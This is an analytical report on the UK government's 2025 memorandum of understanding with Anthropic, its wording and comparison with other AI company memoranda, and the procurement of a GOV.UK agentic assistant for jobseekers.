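# The UK–Anthropic memorandum of February 2025 and the GOV.UK jobseeker assistant

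## The parties, the basic terms and the order of events

On 13 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, signed a Memorandum of Understanding on AI opportunities. The memorandum is short, not legally binding, and mostly about using AI to help people find government information and services online. In January 2026 Kyle's former department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), announced that Anthropic would help build and pilot an AI assistant for jobseekers on GOV.UK, the government's website.

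Anthropic presented the jobseeker assistant as work that "builds on" the memorandum. Perhaps a year of talks under the memorandum produced the project, or perhaps both came out of the same government policy and would have happened anyway. The order of the dates doesn't show which is true, especially as there was a public tender in between.

### GOV.UK, GDS and DSIT

GOV.UK is where central government publishes its guidance and where people start many official tasks, such as applying for a benefit or taxing a car. The Government Digital Service (GDS) builds and runs it. The Labour government elected in July 2024 decided to move GDS and two related teams from the Cabinet Office to DSIT (Dunton, 2025, *DSIT blueprint unpacks vision for 'new' Government Digital Service*). In January 2025 ministers merged GDS, those two teams and some smaller ones into a single unit, also called GDS.

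The enlarged Government Digital Service set out its plans in *Same name, new ambitions* (2025). Staff wrote that people should not have to work out for themselves which benefits are worth applying for. They announced a GOV.UK App and explained, in reply to a reader, that about 60% of visits to the website already came from mobile devices. They also admitted that government still struggled to recruit and keep people with the right digital skills, which may help explain why an offer of outside engineers later looked attractive.

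Rishi Sunak's government created DSIT in 2023 to bring science, technology and digital policy into one department. By the time of the signing, the same secretary of state was responsible for both GDS, a potential customer of Anthropic, and the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, including Anthropic's. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment piece for the Institute for Government think tank, counted this breadth as a strength because one department could consider AI as a whole.

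### Anthropic, Claude and the word "agentic"

Dario and Daniela Amodei, former executives of OpenAI, co-founded Anthropic. Amazon had invested $4 billion in the company before the memorandum, and the UK competition regulator cleared the investment in September 2024, according to Silicon UK's *UK Government Partners Anthropic AI To Improve Public Services*. Anthropic's main product is Claude, a family of large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and write new text in response to what a user types. Other organisations can build their own services on Claude.

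When it announced the memorandum in February 2025, Anthropic pointed to public bodies that already used Claude. Swindon Borough Council used it to convert complex documents into formats that are easier to read for people with learning disabilities, and the European Parliament used it to search its archives. The health department in Washington, DC had a bilingual chatbot, and the software firm Palantir was bringing Claude into classified American intelligence work. As Anthropic described them, none of these took a member of the public through an official process from start to finish, so the jobseeker assistant would be a more ambitious kind of service.

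The ambitious part of the project is that the assistant is meant to be "agentic". DSIT's main AI policy document of the time, discussed below, defined agentic systems as ones that "can be given an objective, then reason, plan and act to achieve it". An ordinary chatbot, asked how to become a care worker, replies with an explanation. An agentic system with the same goal might ask about the person's experience, look for a suitable course, compare vacancies and start on an application. There is no sharp line between the two, and the term covers a wide range of systems. Anthropic calls the jobseeker assistant agentic because it is meant to guide people through government processes with individual support. Guiding someone through a process involves less than carrying it out for them, so readers cannot tell from the label alone how much the assistant can do.

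GDS has a separate chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from published government guidance. It now runs on Claude too, and the two are easy to confuse, but test results for GOV.UK Chat do not cover the jobseeker assistant.

### What a memorandum of understanding is

Under English law a written deal is a contract only if, among other things, both sides meant it to have legal consequences. EM Law (2025), a law firm, calls this the key question in deciding whether a memorandum of understanding is binding. The document's title does not settle it, so careful drafters state the intention outright. Usually the parties have no such intention. The University of Cambridge's *Memorandum of Understanding (MOU)*, a guide for its own staff, describes a memorandum as a shared intention to explore working together, with no legal obligations unless the text expressly creates them. A buyer with a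 contract can sue a supplier who fails to deliver, while a party to an ordinary memorandum can complain or walk away.

The British government has long used such documents with other states to make political commitments that are not legally binding. In a table of terminology published by the Council of Europe, "will" replaces the "shall" of a treaty, the sides are "participants" rather than "parties", and the word "agreement" stays out of the title. These are diplomatic conventions, and a department doesn't have to follow them with a company. Kyle's text does keep "agreement" out of its title, but the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release that made the signing public, announced a "new agreement" with an "AI giant".

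Some reports call the memorandum by another name. The Decoder's *UK government taps Anthropic AI to help citizens find jobs*, for instance, traces the jobseeker assistant to a "declaration of intent signed in February 2025". That is a fair description of the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which DSIT published, but there is no separate document called a declaration of intent. The memorandum's closing lines describe it as voluntary and not legally binding.

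Governments sometimes sign memoranda with companies that neither side can enforce in order to save money. The UK government's central buying agency negotiates memoranda that fix discounts for the whole public sector, and GCA's *Technology Memorandums of Understanding* lists about a dozen suppliers, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud. The Microsoft arrangement runs for five years from November 2024. A public body that wants the discounted price must still run a lawful procurement.

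The memorandum with Anthropic contains no prices and belongs to a newer type, which DSIT later used with other AI companies. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, listed five signatories in a written answer to Parliament in March 2026: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Cohere and Anthropic (Narayan (2026), in *Government Departments*). Anthropic's memorandum was the first, and it was not exclusive. The same month, Narayan was asked whether the government had agreed measurable deliverables with three of these companies. He replied that the memoranda were there "to support industry cooperation" (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). He named some work in progress, including the GOV.UK assistant, but no agreed deliverables.

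Cooperation of this sort is quick, and it needs no competitive tender because the government buys nothing. Officials learn what a company is about to release, while the company learns what the government may want to buy and gains a public association with it. But outsiders have very little to hold either side to. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, called the later OpenAI memorandum "very thin on detail", and Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government's OpenAI deal* pointed out that it contained no measure of success. The Anthropic memorandum has no such measure either.

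### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) set out the policy behind these events. It was published on 13 January 2025, one month before the signing. Kyle had commissioned the entrepreneur Matt Clifford to write it as a national plan for AI. Its 50 recommendations covered the foundations of AI, such as computing power, data and skills; the use of AI across the public and private sectors; and the building of strong British AI companies.

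For public services Clifford proposed a method in three stages, "Scan, Pilot, Scale".

- **Scan:** departments keep up a current picture of what AI can do and match it to their hardest problems. One recommendation here is for "two-way partnerships" with AI companies, in which officials meet product teams, hear about coming releases and influence development by describing the government's own difficulties.
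- **Pilot:** teams build prototypes quickly, or buy them through a light procurement process, then evaluate them robustly and publish the results. Controls get heavier only as the sums of money grow.
- **Scale:** the government picks the pilots that worked and rolls them out beyond the organisation that ran them, with central funding. Clifford suggested national AI tenders for this stage, designed to let new suppliers in.

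The government adopted the method in its response to the plan, as SCL's *UK Government issues response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan* recorded. A year later, DSIT assessed its own progress on the plan in its report *One Year On* and counted its commitments as met on 38 of the 50 actions.

The memorandum fits the first stage closely. It is the kind of two-way partnership Clifford had in mind, and it shares wording with Kyle's foreword to the plan about "shared economic prosperity, improved public services" and personal opportunity. The jobseeker assistant, as something to build and pilot, belongs to the second stage. One can therefore reasonably argue that both followed from an earlier policy, which called for partnerships with AI companies in general without naming Anthropic. The method is also a fair standard for judging the assistant, since Clifford's idea of a pilot included evaluation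 and publication.

The choice of an American partner fits less easily with one part of the plan. Clifford wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with national champions of its own, and the government credited the Anthropic deal to its new Sovereign AI unit, whose name suggests a more domestic focus. The plan does allow for such a partnership, because it also urged ministers to buy from innovative suppliers around the world and to be the best partner a frontier company could find.

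### The week of the signing

Kyle and Amodei signed the memorandum on a Thursday, days after the AI Action Summit in Paris, where the UK had joined the United States in refusing to sign the closing declaration. Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference the next day that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government announced the memorandum and the name change in the same press release.

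In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform*, a Fortune article, Meyer (2025) interpreted the institute's new name as a change of direction. He wrote that the institute would no longer monitor harms to society such as bias and misinformation, and that it no longer appeared to be focusing on the danger of AI escaping human control. He linked this to a British wish to align with the Trump administration. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told him that the narrower approach risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed".

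The government gave a different reason, saying the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and his written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), described these as the priorities the institute's staff had always had.

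Meyer has the stronger argument on bias. He pointed out that the institute had earlier invited grant applications on the same societal questions it was now setting aside, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing was changing. In a letter to Onwurah ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) confirmed that bias would not be a focus and that other DSIT programmes were dealing with it. Meyer's report looks weaker on loss of control. In the same letter, Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the country must not ignore them.

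The change has some bearing on the jobseeker assistant, because biased careers advice could do harm that is hard to notice, for instance by steering similar people towards different jobs. After February 2025, the best-known government tester of AI models was not the body to rely on to check for such bias.

### Timeline

- **13 February 2025:** Kyle and Amodei sign the memorandum, and DSIT publishes it the next day.
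- **March 2025:** The government issues a market notice, an early signal to possible suppliers ahead of a tender.
- **August 2025:** The tender for the assistant opens, under the name GOV.UK Companion or Agentic AI Companion.
- **January 2026:** DSIT announces that Anthropic will help build and pilot the jobseeker assistant.
- **May 2026:** GDS launches GOV.UK Chat, the separate question-answering chatbot, in the GOV.UK App.
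- **July 2026:** The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolishes DSIT and divides its work among other departments.

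## What the memorandum says and what it binds

The memorandum is about 400 words long. It doesn't mention jobseekers, an AI assistant, GOV.UK or GDS. The closest it comes to the later project is a sentence in which DSIT and Anthropic say they are exploring how AI tools could improve the way people "access government information and services online". That wording is broad enough to cover a jobseeker assistant or a better search box.

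The memorandum gives so little detail that its verbs are the best guide to how much each side was taking on. *‘Good’ or ‘bad’ practices on the types of provisions* (Hill, 2024) sets out the diplomatic conventions for such wording. Under them, even "will", the strongest verb in the memorandum, states an intention and creates no duty.

### The three sections of the text

Section I contains only shared aims. It opens with the prediction that AI could "revolutionize how governments operate", then records a "shared intention" to work together on the most consequential opportunities and to foster responsible development. These aims are too general for anyone to say when either side has met or missed them.

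Section II, the core of the document, starts with a joint undertaking in which the government and Anthropic "are collaborating to explore the potential of advanced AI tools" for online information and services. The present tense implies that talks had already begun. But "explore" is a weak commitment, since two or three meetings and a negative conclusion would fulfil it. The stated purpose is to advance good practice in the public sector's use of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) and to encourage cooperation between government and "leading AI innovators", in the plural.

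In the next clause, the government alone promises that, as it tries to improve people's experience of services, it "will prioritize" responsiveness to public needs, privacy and building trust. It intends these principles to guide "the development and implementation of AI-enabled solutions", the only phrase in the section about building AI services rather than exploring them. Anthropic makes no matching promise anywhere in the memorandum, which is odd given that it is the possible supplier and the government is the customer. The gap matters less than it might seem, because a company that later builds a public service has privacy duties under data protection law and its contract.

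Section II ends with its firmest wording. DSIT and Anthropic "will continue their research collaboration" through AISI on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, and will work together to reduce those risks. This is also a joint undertaking, but a fairly safe one to make because the two sides were already doing the research.

Section III lists topics for later. Two hedges come before the list, since the sides "intend to deepen" their partnership "by exploring additional opportunities". The topics are:

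- scientific progress through AI
- the supply chain for advanced AI and the UK's future infrastructure
- support for startups, universities and other organisations
- "situational awareness", which here means using Anthropic's Economic Index to understand how AI is entering the economy.

Anthropic had launched the Economic Index that week. Meyer explained that it draws on anonymised conversations with Claude to infer how people use AI across the economy. Although a minister signed the memorandum, its item on startups uses a supplier's sales language, referring to "Anthropic's state-of-the-art systems and tools".

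Anthropic's own statement of 14 February described the collaboration more confidently than the signed text does. It said the work would focus on the potential of Claude, where the signed text refers to "advanced AI tools", and that it would "establish" best practices, where the signed text aims to "advance" them. It also left out the government's three principles. This is normal for a company announcement, and ministers evidently didn't mind the mention of Claude, since Amodei also named it in his quotation for the UK government press release. But someone who read only Anthropic's statement would think the government had picked a product to explore, although the signed text doesn't commit it to one.

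### What is missing

The memorandum has no financial terms, deliverables, rules on data or termination clause, and its only date is the date of signature. It does not give Anthropic exclusivity. The Economic Index is the only thing of Anthropic's that it mentions by name.

The document's non-binding status does not easily explain these gaps, although *Computing* gave that explanation for the lack of performance measures in the later OpenAI memorandum. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) with DSIT was equally non-binding, yet it set a term of twelve months, with a possible extension of six. It stated that no money would change hands and that either side could leave with a month's notice. The two sides also agreed on who would own any new intellectual property, on resolving disputes by consultation and on reporting any loss or leak of information within 24 hours.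 DSIT could also end its participation if the institute failed to carry out the project.

That memorandum covered one defined job, a review for the department's AI regulation team, so there was more to write down. DSIT and Anthropic had no project yet, or none that they named, but they could easily have included an end date and a named contact. When Burnham abolished DSIT in July 2026, their memorandum had no end date and no clause on who would take over the department's side.

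### The closing clause

The memorandum closes with two sentences on its own status. The first describes it as "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". The legal phrase "without prejudice" here means that the memorandum does not affect any contract the two sides have or later sign.

A High Court case decided two months after the signing, *Jean-Daniel Cohen & Ors v RiverRock European Capital Partners LLP & Anor* (2025), gives an example of a binding memorandum. Three investors had advanced €3 million to a finance firm, RiverRock, under a six-page memorandum of understanding. The wider deal fell through and they asked for their money back. The firm argued that the terms were too uncertain to bind it. The deputy judge, Houseman, ruled for the investors without a full trial. *Memorandums of Understanding*, a law firm's note on the case by Fleming, attributes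 the ruling to the wording of the document. The memorandum stated that it was legally binding, and its repayment terms (a written notice, at least 14 days to pay, 10% interest) were complete enough for a court to apply.

Kyle and Amodei's memorandum disclaims legal effect, and even without the disclaimer a judge would struggle to decide what "explore" required of anyone. A member of the public who thought the government had neglected privacy would have to rely on data protection law rather than the memorandum.

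The second sentence, that the memorandum "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions", is clumsily worded. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025), signed four months later with a Canadian AI company, omits the word "against", which makes the likely meaning clear. Signing does not determine what the government later buys or from whom, so Anthropic gained no right to a contract and its rivals can still compete for one.

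A company that has spent months hearing about officials' problems may know things that its rivals don't. The memorandum contains no safeguard against this, but the *Procurement Act 2023* requires a public body that consults suppliers before a tender to take steps to ensure that they don't gain an unfair advantage. If a supplier gains one that the public body cannot avoid, the body must exclude that supplier from the competition. These duties apply when the body consults suppliers about a particular purchase. Whether they would also apply to general talks under a memorandum depends on what the two sides discussed, and DSIT and Anthropic did not commit to publishing any record of that.

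Ministers also face pressures other than legal ones. Both sides had publicly announced the partnership, so a minister who dropped it would have had to explain why. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* noted that the OpenAI memorandum left ministers free to accept a deal on Claude instead. But officials can come to depend on a company's tools even under a non-binding memorandum, and the article suggested that this dependence benefits the company, since officials may then favour it in policy decisions.

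### Comparison with other memoranda

DSIT's later memoranda show which parts of the Anthropic text were routine. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) ends with the same two sentences as the Anthropic text, including the clumsy "against". Both open with high hopes for AI and promise cooperation on security risks. The OpenAI memorandum covers more ground, including justice, defence and education, but its verbs are weaker. Five of its sentences describe what the two sides "may" do, a word that does not appear in the Anthropic text.

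DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI* (2025) covers research on telecoms networks. It leaves resource commitments and timelines to "subsequent agreements", which at least makes clear that it contains neither.

By December 2025 the department had become more careful. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) sets a term of 36 months and states that it creates no financial commitments. The two sides may not process personal data between them without a separate data-sharing agreement. They also state that they don't intend any activity that could create a conflict of interest in later procurement.

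The company's side of that memorandum is more specific too. Google DeepMind will give British scientists priority access to its latest scientific tools, four of which the text names, and will "seek to develop" a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum. It also "may offer engineering expertise" to government departments. The Anthropic memorandum doesn't mention engineers, although company engineers later worked beside government staff on the jobseeker project. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announced a separate research memorandum with its own list of topics.

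Australia signed a memorandum with Anthropic in April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026). Like the British one, it covers the Economic Index, supply chains and support for startups, which suggests that Anthropic tends to offer these to governments. But Australia obtained more in writing. For example, Anthropic "will align its Australian operations" with the government's expectations for data centres. The Australian text also rules out preferential treatment in both procurement and regulatory decisions, while the British clause covers only procurement, even though DSIT also made AI policy and oversaw AISI.

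| Memorandum | Term | Position on later procurement | What the company alone undertakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT–Anthropic, February 2025 | None stated | Not prejudiced | Nothing |
| DSIT–NVIDIA, June 2025 | Left to later agreements | Not prejudiced | Intends to give university researchers tools and training |
| DSIT–Cohere, June 2025 | None stated | Not prejudiced | Will give research fellows access to its models |
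| DSIT–OpenAI, July 2025 | None stated | Not prejudiced | Nothing |
| DSIT–Google DeepMind, December 2025 | 36 months | No advantage or disadvantage to the company | Priority access to scientific tools, and to its models for AISI |
| Australian Government–Anthropic, April 2026 | None stated | No preferential treatment | Will meet expectations for data centres |

The Cohere and OpenAI memoranda are the most useful comparisons for judging whether the Anthropic memorandum led to the assistant. The Cohere memorandum names GDS as a possible partner to "develop and pilot AI tools". The OpenAI memorandum includes helping citizens to "navigate public services more effectively", which arguably describes the jobseeker assistant better than anything in the Anthropic memorandum. In the summer of 2025, someone who had read all three could have made a case for any of the companies as the one that would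 build an assistant for GOV.UK. The best evidence for a link in the Anthropic memorandum's wording is that it lists online public services first among its practical aims.

### The criticism and the ministers' answers

The sharpest criticism came in July 2025 and concerned the OpenAI memorandum. City AM's *Labour’s OpenAI deal lacks transparency* noted that the memorandum had no legal enforcement mechanism. Computing quoted Martha Dark of the campaign group Foxglove, who accused the government of a "credulous approach" to the technology industry's sales pitch and stressed how valuable public data would be to OpenAI. Wayne Holmes, a professor at University College London, called signing a memorandum with an AI company "just crazy". A DSIT spokesperson replied that OpenAI would get no access to government datasets and that any procurement would follow the usual processes. Narayan (2025), in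 *OpenAI*, gave Parliament the same assurance about data and added that the memorandum did not commit the government to any spending.

The complaint about enforcement applies equally to Anthropic's memorandum, because it has the same closing clause. The complaint about data is weaker in both cases, because neither document creates any rights, including a right to data.

Some of the vagueness is also justified, because a memorandum that leaves procurement open can't reasonably name both the product and the seller. If Kyle had signed a promise in February 2025 that Anthropic would build an assistant for jobseekers, the August tender would have looked like a sham, and competitors would have had grounds to complain. But this doesn't justify leaving out a review date or a list of questions to explore, since neither would have favoured a bidder. The Google DeepMind memorandum shows that DSIT could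 be more specific and still keep later competitions open.

The fate of the OpenAI memorandum gives the critics some support. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported that DSIT, replying to a freedom of information request, confirmed it had "not undertaken any trials" under the memorandum. The request came from Valliance, an AI consultancy, which has an interest in faster adoption. The reply was also about DSIT's own trials and did not rule out work elsewhere in government. Even so, the two memoranda DSIT signed have the same closing clause and overlapping aims, so their wording can't explain why only Anthropic went on to build an assistant for GOV.UK.

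Ministers had several chances to tell Parliament what the Anthropic memorandum was producing. In July 2025 Feryal Clark, then a junior minister at DSIT, was asked about progress with the company since the announcement. She replied that the department had "continued to deepen its collaboration" and was working with Anthropic and others on "strategically important capabilities". She named no project and didn't mention public services. The tender for the assistant opened the following month, so she may have wanted to avoid suggesting that a likely bidder already had the work, or there may have been nothing to report.

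The most direct question came in March 2026 and concerned "specific, measurable deliverables" from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. After his line about industry cooperation, Narayan referred the questioner to the full texts on GOV.UK. He then wrote that the government was already working with these firms "to deliver on UK objectives". As examples, he said that Anthropic was developing "an AI assistant to transform GOV.UK services" and that OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice to support businesses with AI innovation. He ended with AISI, which researches serious AI risks with the companies and helps to find vulnerabilities in their models. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed dozens of these vulnerabilities before releasing the models.

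Narayan did not answer the question with a yes or a no. His reference to the published texts comes close to a no, because the Anthropic memorandum contains no deliverables. The work he listed is real, and the AISI example includes a rough count of results. He gave the assistant as an example of the government working with Anthropic, but he did not write that the company was building it under the memorandum. His description would be just as true if the assistant had come about through the tender alone.

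Another question that month was how many of the department's AI memoranda were with companies headquartered in the UK. Narayan gave no number and replied that all five signatories had "significant office presence or headquarters in the UK". Google DeepMind is hard to classify because it has its headquarters in London, but the party to its memorandum is Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

On 24 March Narayan called the memoranda "a framework for voluntary collaboration" and wrote that existing competition and procurement rules applied to AI partnerships as they did in other sectors. In July 2026 the House of Commons science and technology committee reported that the government lacked a wider framework for technology partnerships and that Britain risked being dependent on foreign suppliers, according to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026).

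## The 2025 tender and how Anthropic came to be chosen

DSIT began its public search for companies to build an agentic assistant for GOV.UK with a preliminary market engagement notice on 25 March 2025, less than six weeks after Kyle and Amodei signed the memorandum. The tender followed on 18 August. In January 2026 the department announced that it would work with Anthropic, but it has published very little about how it chose the company.

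### The March notice and the National AI Tender

DSIT's *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025) invited suppliers to a 30-minute webinar six days later, with at most two people from each organisation. The government used the name "National AI Tender" for a new way of inviting AI developers to work with it on building national public services. DSIT planned to follow the Action Plan's stages of Scan, Pilot and Scale, with "go/no-go gates" at which it could stop, and to end with a service for every GOV.UK user.

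DSIT invited companies developing agentic AI with "their own bespoke Large Language Models". It said the first contracts would not be relevant to consultancies, integrators (firms that fit other companies' products into a client's systems) or firms that deploy or license AI, unless they joined another bidder. Very few companies train frontier models, so most British AI firms could not have led a bid on these terms. DSIT nevertheless marked the opportunity as particularly suitable for small businesses and charities.

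There is a reasonable case for the restriction. Officials wanted to find out whether agentic systems could work in a public service at all, and the companies that train the models know most about how they fail and can change them. DSIT also told the excluded firms that later contracts might suit them. The drawback is that a model developer has an incentive to design an assistant around its own model, while an integrator might have proposed one that could switch between several.

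In the notice, DSIT described the Scan stage as already under way or finished. This stage had consisted of "two-way partnerships with AI vendors", the kind of contact that Clifford had recommended, so some companies had already had a chance to learn what the government wanted. DSIT did not name the vendors, but by March 2025 it had signed only one of its five AI memoranda, the one with Anthropic.

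### What had changed by August

DSIT had expected the pilot contract to start in May 2025, but ministers did not announce the tender until Saturday 16 August, in the UK government press release *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*. DSIT opened the tender the following Monday.

The government asked frontier AI companies to contribute specialists who would work with its own AI experts in a "hybrid team" to build a prototype over six to twelve months. The government would keep ownership of the product. If the technology passed an evaluation at each stage, a national rollout could begin in late 2027, and use would be optional. Ministers hoped later versions would help with other life events. After a house move, for example, an agent might update a driving licence, find a new GP and change the person's voter registration.

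The formal notice, DSIT's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), was much shorter. It differed from the March notice in several ways.

| | Market notice, 25 March 2025 | Tender notice, 18 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | An agentic version of GOV.UK Chat | GOV.UK Companion, integrated with the GOV.UK App |
| First users | People aged 16 to 34 | People entering or re-entering work, with no age range |
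| Suppliers sought | Developers with their own language models | "Suitable organisations", with any conditions on a separate procurement portal |
| Procedure | Competitive flexible procedure | Below-threshold open competition |
| Estimated value | £0 | £0 |
| Contract dates | 16 May 2025 to 15 May 2026 | 1 October 2025 to 1 October 2026, extendable to 1 April 2027 |

The largest change was in the intended users. In March DSIT had in mind education, apprenticeships and careers guidance for people aged 16 to 34. The press release dropped the age range but still gave getting young people into work as its main example. Two days later, the tender notice listed the first focus as "(re)entering the workforce", which covers a school leaver, a parent returning after ten years at home and a 55-year-old who has just lost a job. DSIT did not explain the change. The wider focus makes the assistant useful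 to more people but harder to test, because good advice for a 17-year-old choosing an apprenticeship has little in common with good advice for the 55-year-old.

The procedure changed because the contract was worth £0. A competitive flexible procedure is one that the buyer designs, often with several rounds, under the full rules of the Procurement Act. Contracts below a set value, including this one, come under lighter rules. DSIT had already estimated the value at £0 in March, so it is unclear why it expected at that point to use a competitive flexible procedure.

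Bidders had until noon on 12 September, or about three and a half weeks. DSIT said it would decide on a "technical evaluation", which is to be expected when bidders charge nothing. It put the detailed criteria in a tender pack on the portal, not in the public notice. The notice used the plural "organisations", so DSIT could appoint more than one, but Anthropic is the only one it has announced.

The description of the Scan stage changed too. The press release described it as user research, early prototyping and a look at what data was available. The March notice had also mentioned user research, so the two accounts are compatible, but the press release left out the partnerships with vendors. A rival company that read only the August documents would not have learned that some AI companies had been discussing the subject with officials for months.

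### Why a company would work for nothing

The notice gave £0 only as an estimate, but suppliers clearly understood that the work would be unpaid. techUK's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025), a briefing by the technology industry's trade association, described it as a twelve-month pro bono pilot. The winner would have to pay its own engineers for up to a year, or eighteen months with the extension.

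According to techUK, a large AI company would get the chance to lead the government's use of AI and to "establish the template for AI-powered public services globally". This is sales language, but the commercial logic is sound, because a government considering an assistant will want to know who has already built one, and GOV.UK is a well-known customer to name. Anthropic announced the project in January 2026 and listed it alongside its work with the governments of Iceland and Rwanda, as part of a "growing trend".

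techUK expected DSIT to run smaller, paid procurements as the pilot developed, perhaps for integration, security, accessibility, data engineering and testing. It suggested these mainly as opportunities for specialist firms that could not afford to bid for the pilot, and warned that DSIT had not confirmed any of them.

The national contract matters more to bidders than the free pilot. DSIT wrote in March that the National AI Tender should end in "national-level procurements", which implies another competition before anyone is paid to run the assistant for the whole country. techUK, however, told its members that the pilot had a "clear pathway to production deployment". The company that runs the pilot may still lose the later contract, but it would enter that competition with a working product and a year's experience of the customer. A bidder could reasonably treat the cost of the pilot as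 an investment in winning the national contract.

### The dispute over free work

Even techUK, which was encouraging its members to take part, acknowledged that the pro bono terms were "limiting participation". A company with billions of dollars in funding can easily lend a team of engineers for a year, but a startup might have to give up paying customers to do so. The terms probably excluded fewer firms than this suggests, because DSIT had made clear in March that it wanted companies with their own language models, and nearly all of those are rich. The firms most likely to have lost out are smaller model developers and groups of specialists that might otherwise have bid together.

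*'Pro bono' or 'land and expand'?*, a commentary by the procurement law scholar Sanchez-Graells, makes the fullest argument against such contracts. It concerns an earlier Ministry of Justice competition, in which consultancies had eight days to offer free help with an AI experiment. Sanchez-Graells suspected that the short deadline and limited information favoured companies that had already talked to the ministry. He also doubted that the contract was worth £0 to the winner, which would get sample cases, access to officials' thinking and know-how that it could reuse elsewhere. European case law, some of which predates Brexit, treats an exchange of services as a contract "for pecuniary interest" even if no money changes hands. He therefore thought the ministry arguably should have followed the full procurement rules.

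His main worry was that if the ministry later wanted to develop the experiment further, it might conclude that only the company that had built it had the necessary knowledge, and give that company a paid contract without a competition. Even with a competition, the ministry would have to find a way to cancel out the company's head start.

DSIT did better than the Ministry of Justice on the first point. It gave bidders more than three times as long, after a public notice five months earlier, and published the tender on the national procurement website. The point about hidden value applies in full, since the winner would spend a year inside GDS learning how government services work. The worry about the next contract also applies in full. Even if the supplier works for free, taxpayers still pay for the government's half of the hybrid team.

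Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave the government's defence in a House of Lords written answer on 11 February 2026. The answer (HL14083, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government*, 2026) described a "test-and-learn approach" in which the government tries out a technology "before committing significant public funds". The government would keep the intellectual property "to prevent vendor lock-in". It would expand a pilot only if the pilot showed measurable benefits to users and met data protection standards, and break clauses in the contract would allow it to stop. She was answering a question about privacy and benefits to users, not replying directly to complaints about competition.

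This is a convincing answer to the risk of waste. British governments have often signed large technology contracts before knowing whether the technology worked, and a free trial with a way out is a sensible precaution. The argument is less convincing on fairness, because a small firm that cannot afford to work unpaid for a year gains nothing from the government's caution. The intellectual property clause should help a later competitor, who could take over the code that the joint team wrote. But that code was written for Anthropic's Claude, so the government would have to adapt the assistant to another company's model and retest it.

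On fairness more broadly, ministers say smaller firms have other ways to sell to government. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that DSIT had written an AI Commercial Strategy to help departments choose how to buy, including methods that support British startups and smaller companies. The obvious test for this project is whether the paid contracts that techUK described ever appear.

### The missing award

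Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that DSIT had "selected" it, but did not mention a tender. DSIT's official record of the procurement, which has the same title as the tender notice, listed only the March and August notices when it was archived in March 2026. It contained no award notice or contract.

There is still good evidence that the January project is the one DSIT put out to tender. Anthropic described its first users as people "entering or re-entering the workforce", almost exactly the words of the August notice. The government's January announcement, as quoted in PublicTechnology's *Government brings in Anthropic and Meta to support service transformation* (2026), described the work as part of a "plan to use AI agents for national government services", a phrase from the August press release. The day after that report, Lloyd was asked about partnerships with AI companies on GOV.UK pilots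 and gave the National AI Tender as an example of how the government had arranged them.

The notice is most likely missing because the contract was worth £0. Ian Murray, then a minister of state at DSIT, told Parliament in March 2026 that the government publishes contracts worth more than £12,000, along with the name of the winning supplier. DSIT's *API Access OpenRouter* (2025), the published record of a £104,000 contract for access to AI models, gives the supplier, the value, the contract dates and the day of signature. The public can find out less about who won the right to build a national AI service, on what terms and when.

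DSIT could have published an award notice anyway, and it had a good reason to, having described this as the first tender of its kind. As things stand, there is no public record of:

- how many companies bid, or which ones
- the detailed criteria and their weights
- the scores
- whether DSIT chose anyone besides Anthropic
- the date of the contract, or its break clauses.

The number of bidders would be the most useful of these. If six companies bid and Anthropic scored highest, the memorandum probably made little difference. If Anthropic was the only bidder, the competition was formally open but had no effect on the result.

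Freedom of information requests have not supplied the missing information. In September 2025 someone asked the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) for all its agreements with a list of technology companies, including Anthropic. The department withheld everything on grounds of cost (DCMS, 2025). That request was very broad and went to a different department. A narrow request for the number of bidders and the evaluation report would be harder to refuse on cost, although officials might argue that the scores were commercially sensitive.

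### Anthropic's contacts with DSIT before the tender

Records of meetings are more informative. UK departments publish lists of the meetings that ministers and senior officials hold with outside organisations, with a short, often vague note of each meeting's purpose.

The first relevant entry is from 12 December 2024, two months before the memorandum. DSIT (2025) recorded that Emily Middleton, a senior official working on the reform of government digital services, met Anthropic to discuss its "work on agentic AI and its potential in public services". The topic was very close to the subject of the later tender, and the meeting took place before the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan. UKTN's *DSIT officials met with Google, Anthropic to discuss AI in public services* (2025) reported that officials also met Google at least eight times that quarter, including once about AI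 and technology in government, and that they met no other company as often.

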